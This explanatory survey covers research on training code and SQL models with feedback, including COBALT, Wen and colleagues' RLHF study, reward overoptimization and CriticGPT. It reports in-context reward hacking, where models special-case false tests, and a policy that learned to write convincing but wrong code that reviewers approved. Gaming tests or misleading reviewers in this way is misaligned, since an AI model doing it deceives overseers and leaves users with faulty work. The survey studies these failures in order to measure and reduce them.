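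They also had human experts play the user with seven text-to-SQL systems on 100 tasks. When the two-stage simulator used GPT-4o, the systems' success rates with it had a correlation of 0.84 with their success rates with the experts, compared with 0.61 for the single-prompt simulator. Seven systems are too few to establish that difference, since the 95% interval around 0.84 runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.98. The correlation would also be just as high if the simulator helped every system succeed 20 percentage points more often than the experts did. The result also doesn't show that the two-stage simulator is more faithful than Yan and colleagues' evaluator, because that evaluator's 0.19 was measured on single sentences, not on averages over many tasks.

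*BIRD-Interact* uses the simulator to evaluate systems. *Beyond Correctness* adopts the same two-stage design and also uses the first stage to record which ambiguities an agent has asked about. If a developer trained an agent against such a simulator, rare failures would matter more than they do in a benchmark. The annotators wrote their 2,100 questions in advance, but an agent in training could find the few phrasings that get the simulator to reveal the gold query, and rely on them instead of learning to ask what the user meant.

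## Learning from a few written comments on Python programs

Python programs are harder to compare than SQL queries, but a developer can run two of them and see which one passes its unit tests. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) used tests in this way to train a code model with people's comments on fewer than 200 failing programs. They named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). Their journal version, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), also applies it to text summaries. The code models date from 2022, so only the comparisons between their scores are still of interest.

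### From a comment to a training example

One task is to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorts the list and adds the first three numbers, whatever their sign. A comment on the program points this out and ends, "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." The repaired program removes those numbers before sorting. ILF turns such comments into training data in five steps.

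1. The code model writes several programs for each task, and the unit tests identify the ones that fail.
2. A person reads a failing program and writes what is wrong and how to fix it.
3. A second model, the rewriter, reads the task, the failing program and the comment, and writes new versions.
4. The tests run on every new version, and the developer discards those that fail.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original code model on pairs of a task and a surviving program.

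The pairs in step 5 leave out the failing program and the comment, so the code model learns to write the right program at the first attempt, without comments from users. Yan and colleagues' error-correction model instead learns to act on a user's correction.

Only the tests determine which rewrites stay in the data, so a rewrite that ignores the comment is kept if it passes, and one that follows the comment exactly is dropped if it fails. A comment about something the tests don't cover, such as readability, may still influence a rewrite, but nothing checks whether it did.

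### What the KL argument claims

Chen and colleagues argue that ILF reduces the KL divergence between the code model and an ideal distribution over programs. For a task t, this target distribution gives each program x a probability proportional to exp(β · R(x, t)), where R is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. With β = 5, any passing program is about 148 times as probable as any failing one. As β grows, the failing programs disappear from the target. (In the reinforcement-learning objective given earlier, β had the opposite effect, because there it weighted the penalty and not the reward.)

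This divergence is an average over programs drawn from the target distribution, and training can change only the probabilities the model assigns to them. Reducing the divergence therefore means raising those probabilities, which is what supervised fine-tuning does.

Nobody can sample programs directly from the target distribution, least of all for tasks that the model always fails. ILF instead samples them through a chain of failing program, comment, rewrite and test. Correcting for this difference would require weighting each program by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the chain. The second probability is a sum over every possible failing program and comment, which nobody can compute. Chen and colleagues assume that it is roughly the same for all the rewrites, because human feedback is of high quality. All passing rewrites then have equal weight,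 and the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on one passing rewrite per task.

This justifies training on programs that pass, but it doesn't explain why comments should be a good way to find them. The dataset's own solutions also pass, so the target gives them the same probability as the rewrites, yet training on them produced a worse model. The target also has the same limits as the tests that define it.

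### Results on 100 test tasks

The tasks come from MBPP, a set of 974 Python problems for beginners, each with a description, a solution and three unit tests. Some descriptions are ambiguous, so Chen and colleagues added one of the tests to each description and kept the other two for evaluation. Their code model, the 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono, wrote 30 programs for each task. On about a third of the tasks, all 30 failed.

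For these tasks, paid annotators picked a failing program that looked easy to repair, commented on it, and then repaired it with as few edits as possible. Chen and colleagues checked the comments and kept 195 examples. Each cost 23 dollars and took 27 minutes on average, including the repair, compared with six minutes for a SPLASH correction.

The rewriter was a second copy of CodeGen, fine-tuned on 44 of the human repairs. Given comments on 128 other tasks, it produced at least one passing program for 61% of them, which gave 78 training examples. Chen and colleagues count 122 comments (44 plus 78), but people had to comment on all 172 programs.

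The rewriter needs to use the comments, and a check before fine-tuning suggests that CodeGen could do so. With ten attempts per program, CodeGen repaired 13.8% of the programs when it received the right comments and 4.0% when Chen and colleagues shuffled the comments among the programs.

The table shows how the code model did on 100 other tasks after fine-tuning on different programs. Pass@10 is the share of tasks for which at least one of ten programs passes.

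| Programs used for fine-tuning | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (CodeGen as released) | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs written by the annotators | 33% | 68% |
| ILF: rewrites from human comments | 36% | 68% |
| Comments and rewrites by InstructGPT, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| Comments and rewrites by InstructGPT, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

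The journal version's headline result, a rise from 22% to 36%, compares CodeGen fine-tuned on MBPP's solutions with CodeGen fine-tuned using ILF. Fine-tuning on those solutions had made CodeGen slightly worse, so ILF's gain over the starting model is 10 points. ILF also scored 3 points higher than fine-tuning on the annotators' own repairs, but on 100 tasks that difference could easily be chance. Even a tie would be useful, because it would mean that a comment and a rewriting model can replace a human repair. It's unclear how much work this saves, because the 27 minutes cover both the comment and the repair. Chen and colleagues assume that commenting is often easier.

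The ILF paper suggests that MBPP's solutions may have done poorly because they are less like CodeGen's own code. More of them have a high perplexity, meaning CodeGen gives them a low probability. The rewrites and the human repairs start from programs that CodeGen wrote, so fine-tuning has less to change. This could account for much of ILF's advantage over MBPP's solutions, and any method that makes small repairs to the model's own programs would have the same benefit.

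### Human comments and InstructGPT's comments

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote the comments and the rewrites for the last two rows of the table. Neither version beat the untrained CodeGen on pass@1. Using InstructGPT on up to 200 tasks improved the results modestly, but they stayed below ILF's.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues read 50 comments from each source. The human comments addressed 1.8 errors on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. Across the full dataset, human comments were also longer, averaging 69 words against InstructGPT's 24. All the programs were faulty, but 14% of InstructGPT's comments said that nothing needed fixing (such as "Great job!"), and 8% had nothing to do with the program. The human sample contained no such comments.

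InstructGPT's comments were clearly worse, but that may not be why the trained model was worse. InstructGPT's rewrites were often correct even when its comments were wrong, and only rewrites that passed the tests became training data. A bad comment could therefore reduce the number of training examples, but it could not directly teach the code model a mistake. Perhaps the trained model was worse because InstructGPT's programs, like MBPP's solutions, were too different from CodeGen's own. Using the same rewriter for InstructGPT's comments as for the human ones would have separated the two explanations.

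The rewriter succeeded less often when a comment addressed more errors. Programs with many errors are harder to repair anyway, so the comment's length may not be the cause.

Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model-written comments to narrow as language models improved. Their comparison used a model from 2022, so it doesn't show whether people still write better comments than the models of 2026.

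### Training the model that writes the comments

In *COFFEE-GYM*, Chae, Kwon and colleagues (2024) train a policy that writes feedback on code. They test whether its comments help other models repair code, but they do not use those comments to train a code-generating model.

Chae and colleagues took programs from a competitive-programming site where people resubmit a solution until it passes. They paired each wrong submission with the same person's final, correct one, which gave 44,782 examples from 742 problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote all the comments. For a helpful comment, it described how the correct program differed from the wrong one. For an unhelpful comment, it described the change between two consecutive wrong submissions. Crowd workers who had passed a Python test rated 100 of the comments at 3.9 out of 5 on average.

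The site keeps its tests secret, so GPT-3.5-Turbo also wrote test inputs, and the expected outputs came from running the correct programs. This gave about 36 tests per problem. In a check of 200 wrong programs, none passed every test.

An editor model uses the comment to revise the incorrect program, and the comment's reward is the share of tests that the revised program passes. If it passes 27 of 36 tests, the reward is 0.75.

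This only works if the editor depends on the comment. Suppose a function should find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, but its loop skips the first number. A helpful comment says to start from index 0, while an unhelpful one says to check that the three positions differ. A strong editor may fix the loop either way, and then both comments earn the same reward. GPT-4-Turbo behaved much like this. Its revisions passed all the tests 53.0% of the time with helpful comments and 51.8% with unhelpful ones.

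Chae and colleagues therefore trained a smaller editor, based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, to follow both good and bad advice, writing the correct program after a helpful comment and a wrong one after an unhelpful comment. Its success rate was then 52.0% with helpful comments and 28.4% with unhelpful ones. Even so, the reward's correlation with the helpful or unhelpful label was only 0.149, slightly above the 0.135 for scores that GPT-4-Turbo gave the comments directly.

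The labels may be part of the problem. If a programmer fixes one of two bugs and the new submission is still wrong, a comment describing that fix is labeled unhelpful, even though it is accurate and useful.

Chae and colleagues used this reward to train a comment writer by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often DeepSeek-Coder 7B, without the special editor training, repaired a program when given different kinds of feedback. HumanEvalFix contains 164 functions with deliberately inserted bugs, and the other test has 180 programs from the competition site.

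| Feedback given to DeepSeek-Coder | HumanEvalFix | Competition programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 33.8% |
| Results of running the code, such as error messages | 68.3% | 38.3% |
| Its own comments | 67.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo's comments | 72.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's comments | 74.4% | 44.4% |
| The trained model's comments | 73.8% | 47.2% |

The trained model's comments clearly worked better than no feedback and about as well as GPT-4-Turbo's, with a difference of only one function on the first test and five programs on the second. They also helped CodeGemma, an editor from a different model family, but less consistently. CodeGemma's success rate rose from 14.4% to 31.1% on the competition programs and from 53.7% to 59.7% on HumanEvalFix, where simply showing it the results of running the code did slightly better (61.6%).

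### Useful to an editor, unlike a user

For the function that skips the first number, a user might write, "it misses some combinations". A comment that identifies the line to change and gives its replacement is more likely to lead to a passing program, so training favours such comments even if few users could write them.

The reward doesn't penalise comments that contain the finished repair, and some of the trained model's comments included the necessary code. This is fine for a programming assistant, but if a developer used the same model to simulate feedback, a code model would be trained on exact diagnoses and then used by people who can only describe what went wrong.

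Crowd workers rated the trained model's comments above those of the open models it was compared with. They judged how accurately the comments identified and corrected errors, not whether a user would say such things or want the resulting program. Chae and colleagues also acknowledge that their training ignores the efficiency and readability of the repaired code. Unlike critics trained to find bugs for human reviewers, this model writes comments that are both read and judged automatically.

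### What later work kept

In *COBALT*, a different group (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to revise their own programs. The code-generation methods they discuss from 2025 and 2026 still use tests and repeated repairs, but largely replace written comments with the results of running the code. One of them, μCode, still trains a second model, which scores programs but writes no feedback.

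In COBALT, the same model writes a program, sees one test the program failed, and revises it. The researchers first recorded sequences of up to three programs and, much like ILF, kept only those with at least one correct program. They then split these into partial sequences and trained the model by reinforcement learning to write the next program. The reward came mainly from hidden tests. After eight revisions, one of the models, Qwen3 8B, solved 38.5% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, up from 32.3% before this training.

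A fully correct program earns 1 for correctness, and one that passes at least half the tests but not all earns only 0.2. This reward replaces COFFEE-GYM's, the share of tests passed, which led models in preliminary runs to keep writing partly correct programs.

### When the test results are wrong

A model that learns to repair code from feedback may also follow feedback that is wrong. To measure this, *COBALT* takes 184 problems and swaps the expected outputs of two tests in each. If the task is to double a number, the tests "3 gives 6" and "5 gives 10" become "3 gives 10" and "5 gives 6". Two of the four visible tests for each problem are now wrong, and after each attempt the model sees one visible test that its program failed. The hidden tests that determine its score remain correct.

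| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, COBALT training | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, COBALT training with false results | 47.7% | 50.6% | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| R1-Distill 8B, COBALT training | 40.3% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
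| R1-Distill 8B, COBALT training with false results | 42.5% | 44.1% | 40.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, lost accuracy, although far more of their initial programs had been correct. GPT-5 often changed a program to fit a false result, then changed it back when a correct result appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less likely to recover, and its accuracy kept falling.

The researchers also counted the revisions that made a program pass a false test it had previously failed. Some added a special case for the false test, such as returning 10 whenever the input is 3. Others changed the program's general logic to fit the test, or solved a different problem from the one in the description. The researchers call all of these revisions in-context reward hacking, because the model adapts to the feedback during a session without further training. In some cases, though, the model may have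 given the tests more weight than its own interpretation of the task, as a programmer might.

Ordinary COBALT training raised the number of such revisions from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill 8B. The researchers conclude that the training made the models more susceptible to false feedback, but the accuracy figures support this less clearly. Over eight revisions, Qwen3 8B lost 4.0 points of accuracy before the training and 5.5 after it, while R1-Distill 8B lost about 5 points both before and after. A revision counts only if the program also passes all the correct visible tests, so a more capable model has more opportunities to produce revisions that count.

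### Training with false results

To make the models more resistant, the researchers also swapped expected outputs in the training problems. They reran the recorded programs on the altered tests and added the false results to the training data, about one false example for every two ordinary ones. Counted revisions fell from 855 to 85 for Qwen3 8B and from 196 to 119 for R1-Distill 8B.

Qwen3 8B now gained accuracy over eight revisions despite the false results. R1-Distill 8B stayed above its starting accuracy for the first three revisions but ended 2 points below it, so its resistance to the false results did not last much beyond the length of the training sequences. In 64 of Qwen3 8B's 85 remaining cases, the program solved a different problem, which is harder to notice in the code than a special case for one input.

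*COBALT* also reports that training with false results may make a model slower to accept correct feedback on harder or less familiar problems. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 8B's accuracy was half a point lower after this training than after ordinary COBALT training, but R1-Distill 8B's was one point higher, so these two results don't establish a general loss.

The method works because the hidden tests stay correct when the feedback is false, so the model gets more reward by ignoring bad feedback. Simulated SQL corrections lack this safeguard, because the same gold query supplies both the correction and the right answer.

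The description in these problems is also assumed to be complete, so a test that contradicts it must be wrong. A real user's correction that conflicts with the original request may be a mistake, or it may state a requirement the user forgot to mention. A model trained to trust the description over later feedback could ignore both kinds of correction.

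## When the reward copies a reviewer who misses errors

COBALT's reward came from correct hidden tests, but a reward can also be based on the judgements of someone who overlooks errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming tasks and questions about long texts. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers usually train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the policy to raise that model's score. In the programming experiment, reviewers approved more of the policy's programs after training, although hardly any more were correct.

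### A reward made of two easy tests

The algorithmic programming problems come from the APPS benchmark. In one, people queue for 25-rouble cinema tickets, and each person has a single 25-, 50- or 100-rouble note. The program must decide whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. Each problem has a reference solution and a set of unit tests (34 on average), and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

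Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to compute the reward during training without reviewers. In a pilot study, reviewers had relied heavily on running simple tests, about 2.4 per program, that contained no large numbers or long strings. The reward is therefore 1 if a program passes the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. A test counts as simple if many of the starting model's programs pass it.

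The rule imitated the reviewers well, partly because it misses many of the same errors. Its correlation with their later judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two reviewers. The full set of tests, which measures correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the reviewers' judgements.

The policy was DeepSeek-Coder 7B. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on APPS solutions and then trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

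### Ten students with ten minutes per program

Wen and colleagues hired 20 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience to judge the results. Each judged ten practice programs, and the ten students who neither cheated nor worked carelessly went on to the main study. These ten had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They did not know whether a program came from the policy before or after training, and no one saw the same problem twice.

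The reviewers stated how confident they were that a program was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. Anything above 50% counted as approval. Their pay depended on the answer:

| Reviewer's answer | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Even a reviewer who was guessing would earn more on average by claiming certainty ($5) than by admitting doubt ($2). Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability. The pay may have made reviewers hastier than they would be at work, but it was the same for programs written before and after training, so it alone can't explain the difference between them.

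### More approval, about the same correctness

Reinforcement learning raised approval by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely increased. A later check by other researchers put the starting model's correctness at 35%. The reviewers' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and their false positive rate, the share of wrong programs they approved, from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on problems the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of problems can't account for its rise.

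Reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.3 points and their error rate by 14.4. Wrongly approving a program raises both rates, while wrongly rejecting one raises the error rate but lowers the approval rate. If the share of correct programs had stayed the same, nearly all of the net increase in errors would therefore have come from approving wrong programs.

Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors on the trained policy's programs, though with so few reviewers the result is only just significant (p = 0.049). They spent slightly longer on each of these programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not put in less effort.

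Before training, the policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests, which the policy had never seen. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the one written after training passed 26.8%, but only the earlier program failed the reviewer's test. The earlier program also made its main decision in a separate function, where the mistake was easy to find. The later one used nested loops and conditions, so the reviewer relied on tests and approved it.

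The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more branches than the starting model's, and fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first. For the cinema problem, the starting model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that they existed, and the reviewer noticed. The trained policy's program included that check and passed all five of the reviewer's tests, but it was still wrong.

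The reward did not measure readability, so it did not discourage tangled code that passed the two tests. The policy could have learned to write such code without aiming to confuse people.

### How approval can rise on its own

Suppose half of a policy's programs are correct, and a reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If training fixes none of the wrong programs but makes them convincing enough that 70% pass review, the overall approval rate rises from 65% to 80%, while half of the programs are still wrong.

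| Out of 100 programs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong but approved | 20 | 35 |
| Approved in total | 65 | 80 |
| Correct in total | 50 | 50 |

A developer who sees only the approvals might assume that the reviewer still approves 90% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones. An 80% approval rate would then mean that 80% of the programs were correct, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The developer would conclude that correctness had risen by 30 points when it had not changed. Approval has become less informative, because the share of approved programs that were correct fell from 69% (45 of 65) before training to 56% (45 of 80) afterwards. A simulated user who rates work too generously would distort the figures in the same way.

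The incentive to write correct programs also weakens as the policy's wrong programs become more convincing. Before training, fixing a wrong program raises its chance of approval from 40% to 90%, a gain of 50 percentage points. Making it more convincing without fixing it gains 30 points and may be easier. Once wrong programs are approved 70% of the time, fixing one gains only 20 points.

### Was the reward the cause?

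Wen and colleagues also trained the policy by giving a reward of 1 only to programs that passed all the APPS tests. Human reviewers then judged its programs on 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness went up, while approval and false positives rose much less than under the two-test reward. The reviewers became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness more closely.

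This control makes the reward the most likely cause. If reinforcement learning in general made programs harder to check, both versions should have misled reviewers about equally. The control also shows that the policy could become more correct under this kind of training, so the model's small size alone doesn't explain the lack of progress under the two-test reward.

Another possible explanation is that the control policy moved less far from the starting model, which might have given it less opportunity to become misleading. A program passes 34 tests less often than two, so this policy earned rewards less often and may have changed less as a result. Comparing the two policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model would help to separate this explanation from the one Wen and colleagues prefer.

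In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a different objection, that the training setup was unrealistic. In the question-answering experiments, the code cut the stories so short that more than 85% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model didn't see the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested this with only one of the two question-answering rewards and without human reviewers.

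Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they found similar limits in its code, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and allowed at most 384 tokens for each program. They suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be harder to review. The control policy misled reviewers much less, so if it had the same limits, as seems likely, they can't be the whole explanation. The limits could still have made the effect larger, since a policy that can't see the whole problem is less likely to earn the reward with a correct program. Chandna and colleagues do not doubt the general risk, and point out that models trained on feedback from real users have learned to mislead those users.

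As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the programming experiment with human reviewers. In the closest newer work, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained code models against test suites that accept some wrong programs. The share of false positives among rewarded programs was 43.8 percentage points higher on tasks with leaky tests than on tasks with sound tests. An audit confirmed that about 48% of the programs counted as false positives were wrong.

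However, that share did not grow during training. It stayed at its first-step level in two model families and fell in a third. Untrained models wrote the same wrong programs, and Zhang found no signs of hacking in the largest group of these programs. Training therefore rewarded mistakes the models already made, without teaching them to make more.

This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, because Zhang measured what the tests accept rather than what people accept. A policy could earn the same share of undeserved rewards throughout training while its code became harder for a person to check. Two easy tests also let more wrong programs pass than most full test suites do. But Zhang's result suggests that an imperfect reward need not make a policy steadily worse, at least over the length of training the study covers.

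### Over-optimising a learned reward

Wen and colleagues used a fixed rule as their programming reward. A learned reward model introduces another gap, between its predictions and people's actual judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is trained too hard against such a model.

Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They then trained smaller proxy models on these labels and used the proxies to improve a policy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score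 rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

They describe the gold score by the policy's distance from the starting model, d, which is the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down again. (This β is not the weight of a KL penalty.)

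With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 when d = α/(2β) = 2. The KL divergence is then 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than the starting model's. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

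Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, and the gold score would never decrease. Something else must go wrong as the policy moves away from the starting model. For example, the proxy's errors may become larger on unusual answers.

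Larger proxy models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned very little. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not give a higher gold score at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning formula still fits. It uses the share of comparisons the policy won, with GPT-4 as judge, in place of the gold score.

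Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation cannot help, and only more data can. But data helps slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%, because the logarithm doubles and its square root grows by a factor of 1.41.

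Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons in their experiments. The peak gold scores fit the formula well (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but a plain log M fits almost as well (0.990). They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

All these studies treat the gold model (or GPT-4) as the truth, so they measure only how badly a proxy copies that model. In the constructed example, even a perfect copy of the reviewer would reward 70% of the wrong programs. A developer who checked the trained policy with the same reviewer would see approval keep rising, with no peak to show when to stop training.

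More data may not help either. In one set of experiments, Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, and the pattern held. But a reviewer who never tries large inputs makes the same mistake every time, so more of that reviewer's judgements would only teach the reward model the mistake more precisely.

### Helping the reviewer find bugs

One way to deal with a reviewer who misses errors is to help the reviewer find them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to write comments on code. They call it a critic, although it describes the problems it finds instead of predicting a score.

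In one example, a function is meant to open files only inside the folder "/safedir", so it checks whether the path begins with those characters. A similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2", would also pass, and CriticGPT points out this flaw. A reviewer who ran only a few simple tests could easily miss it. CriticGPT's review also exaggerates some minor issues.

To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues needed programs with known bugs that were hard to find. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.

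The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered program, including their own description of the bug. They rated each critique overall and on whether it found the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, raised trivial complaints or invented a problem. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. A search procedure then generated several critiques for each program and chose one by its predicted rating and number of comments.

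For the evaluation, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each. Other contractors compared these with CriticGPT's without knowing who wrote which. CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with natural errors, which an earlier reviewer had already noticed, the raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. The natural errors were milder and easier for people to find than the inserted ones.

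CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints, at a rate McAleese and colleagues describe as "still quite high". The rate was lower than ChatGPT's but much higher than that of contractors working alone. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit or delete them made fewer of these errors than CriticGPT did. Compared with contractors working alone, they made more of these errors but wrote more thorough critiques.

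Invented bugs matter for training because they can lead a reviewer to reject correct programs. In the constructed example, suppose CriticGPT's help reduces approval of wrong programs from 70% back to 40%, but its invented bugs also reduce approval of correct programs from 90% to 75%. Fixing a wrong program then raises its chance of approval by 35 percentage points, compared with 20 without help and 50 before the policy learned to be convincing.

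CriticGPT's success may not carry over to problems like those in APPS. In a separate experiment, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and 20 minutes to choose the right one without running the code. Comments from an early version of the critic, without the search procedure, did not help significantly. The researchers suspect the critic could not find the bugs because the programs came from a much larger effort, in which they sampled many solutions to each problem.

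"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" did not test whether giving reviewers CriticGPT's help leads to better code from a trained policy, because running the whole training process with and without CriticGPT would have been too expensive. The paper assumes that catching more bugs gives better training data, but it notes that a critic may also introduce consistent errors. A policy trained on the assisted reviews could then learn to write bugs that both the reviewer and CriticGPT miss.

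## A critic trained on developers' sessions and on the code they kept

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to judge code reviews. Developers who work with a coding agent also judge its code whenever they keep, rewrite or delete it. Wang and colleagues used these decisions to train a critic for OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. The critic predicts whether the developer will keep the agent's code.

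OpenHands already had a critic for benchmark tasks. According to OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, the critic learned from a single reward at the end of each run, and each earlier step received 99% of the value of the step after it. A real session has no such reward, and it often has no clear end because the developer can always ask for another change.

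### Segments and their labels

Wang and colleagues therefore cut each session into segments. A segment begins with a user message and ends when the agent reports that it has finished. If the user replies, the reply begins a new segment. Their 38,241 conversations gave 151,837 segments.

The labels come from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can accept (merge) or decline. About 6% of the segments (9,750) have a merge label. All segments linked to the same pull request have the same label, even if later work overwrote some of them.

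Only 4% of segments (5,349) have a code-survival label, because assigning one requires knowing which commits, or saved sets of changes, came from the segment. Wang and colleagues searched the agent's tool output for commit identifiers and matched them to the pull request. They left ambiguous cases unlabelled, preferring fewer labels to wrong ones. Every segment with a survival label therefore led to committed code. If a developer only asked how a function works, the segment has no survival label, however good the answer was.

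### Measuring code survival

Code survival is the share of a segment's committed lines that remain when the pull request is merged:

survival = lines still present in the merged version / lines added or changed in the segment's commits

Suppose a developer asks for a page that exports rental records, and the agent commits 100 lines. The developer replies that the dates should use the customer's time zone, and the agent replaces 40 of the lines. The pull request is then merged. The first request's segment has a survival of 60/100 = 0.6, and the reply's segment has 40/40 = 1. Both segments have the same merge label, so only survival shows that the developer wasn't satisfied with the first version. It doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the time zone or the developer thought of it later.

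Wang and colleagues tried three ways of turning survival into a training target. The table shows the target each one gives for the segment with a survival of 0.6, and the loss if the critic predicts 0.6.

| Rule | Target | Loss for a prediction of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: predict the share itself | 0.6 | (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0 |
| Rounding: success if at least half survives | 1 | −ln(0.6) = 0.51 |
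| Strict: success only if everything survives | 0 | −ln(1 − 0.6) = 0.92 |

The strict rule gave the best critic, but it favours small changes. If every line had an independent 1% chance of being replaced before the merge, a 10-line change would survive whole 90% of the time and a 100-line change only 37% of the time, even though the lines in both were equally good.

### Twenty-four features labelled by o3

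With so few outcome labels, most segments would have been useless for training. Wang and colleagues therefore added 24 features, called Critic Rubrics, that a reader can judge from the session alone. o3 and Claude Opus 4 generated candidate patterns for separating successful from unsuccessful work, and human experts merged, split and redefined them.

Thirteen features describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the user's goal, skipping tests or adding something nobody requested (scope creep). Nine describe the user, including their overall sentiment and whether they correct the agent, show frustration or ask it to undo its work. The last two record infrastructure failures, one for those the agent caused and one for those it didn't.

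OpenAI's o3 then labelled every segment. It saw the agent's work and the user's next message, if there was one, but not whether the code was merged or survived. Its instructions were to mark a feature as present only if it could point to specific evidence. They also distinguish similar features. For example, "Use DESC not ASC" is a correction, because the agent had the right goal but got a detail wrong. If the user wanted a summary and received a rewrite, the agent misunderstood the goal.

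Wang and colleagues checked whether the features were related to success. On SWE-bench, success means passing the unit tests, while in real sessions it depends on what happened to the code. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the success rate was when o3 found the feature.

| Feature | SWE-bench | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −1 |
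| Misunderstood intention | −25 | −5 |
| Scope creep | −2 | +4 |
| User asks to remove or revert work | not applicable | −13 |
| User shows frustration | not applicable | +1 |

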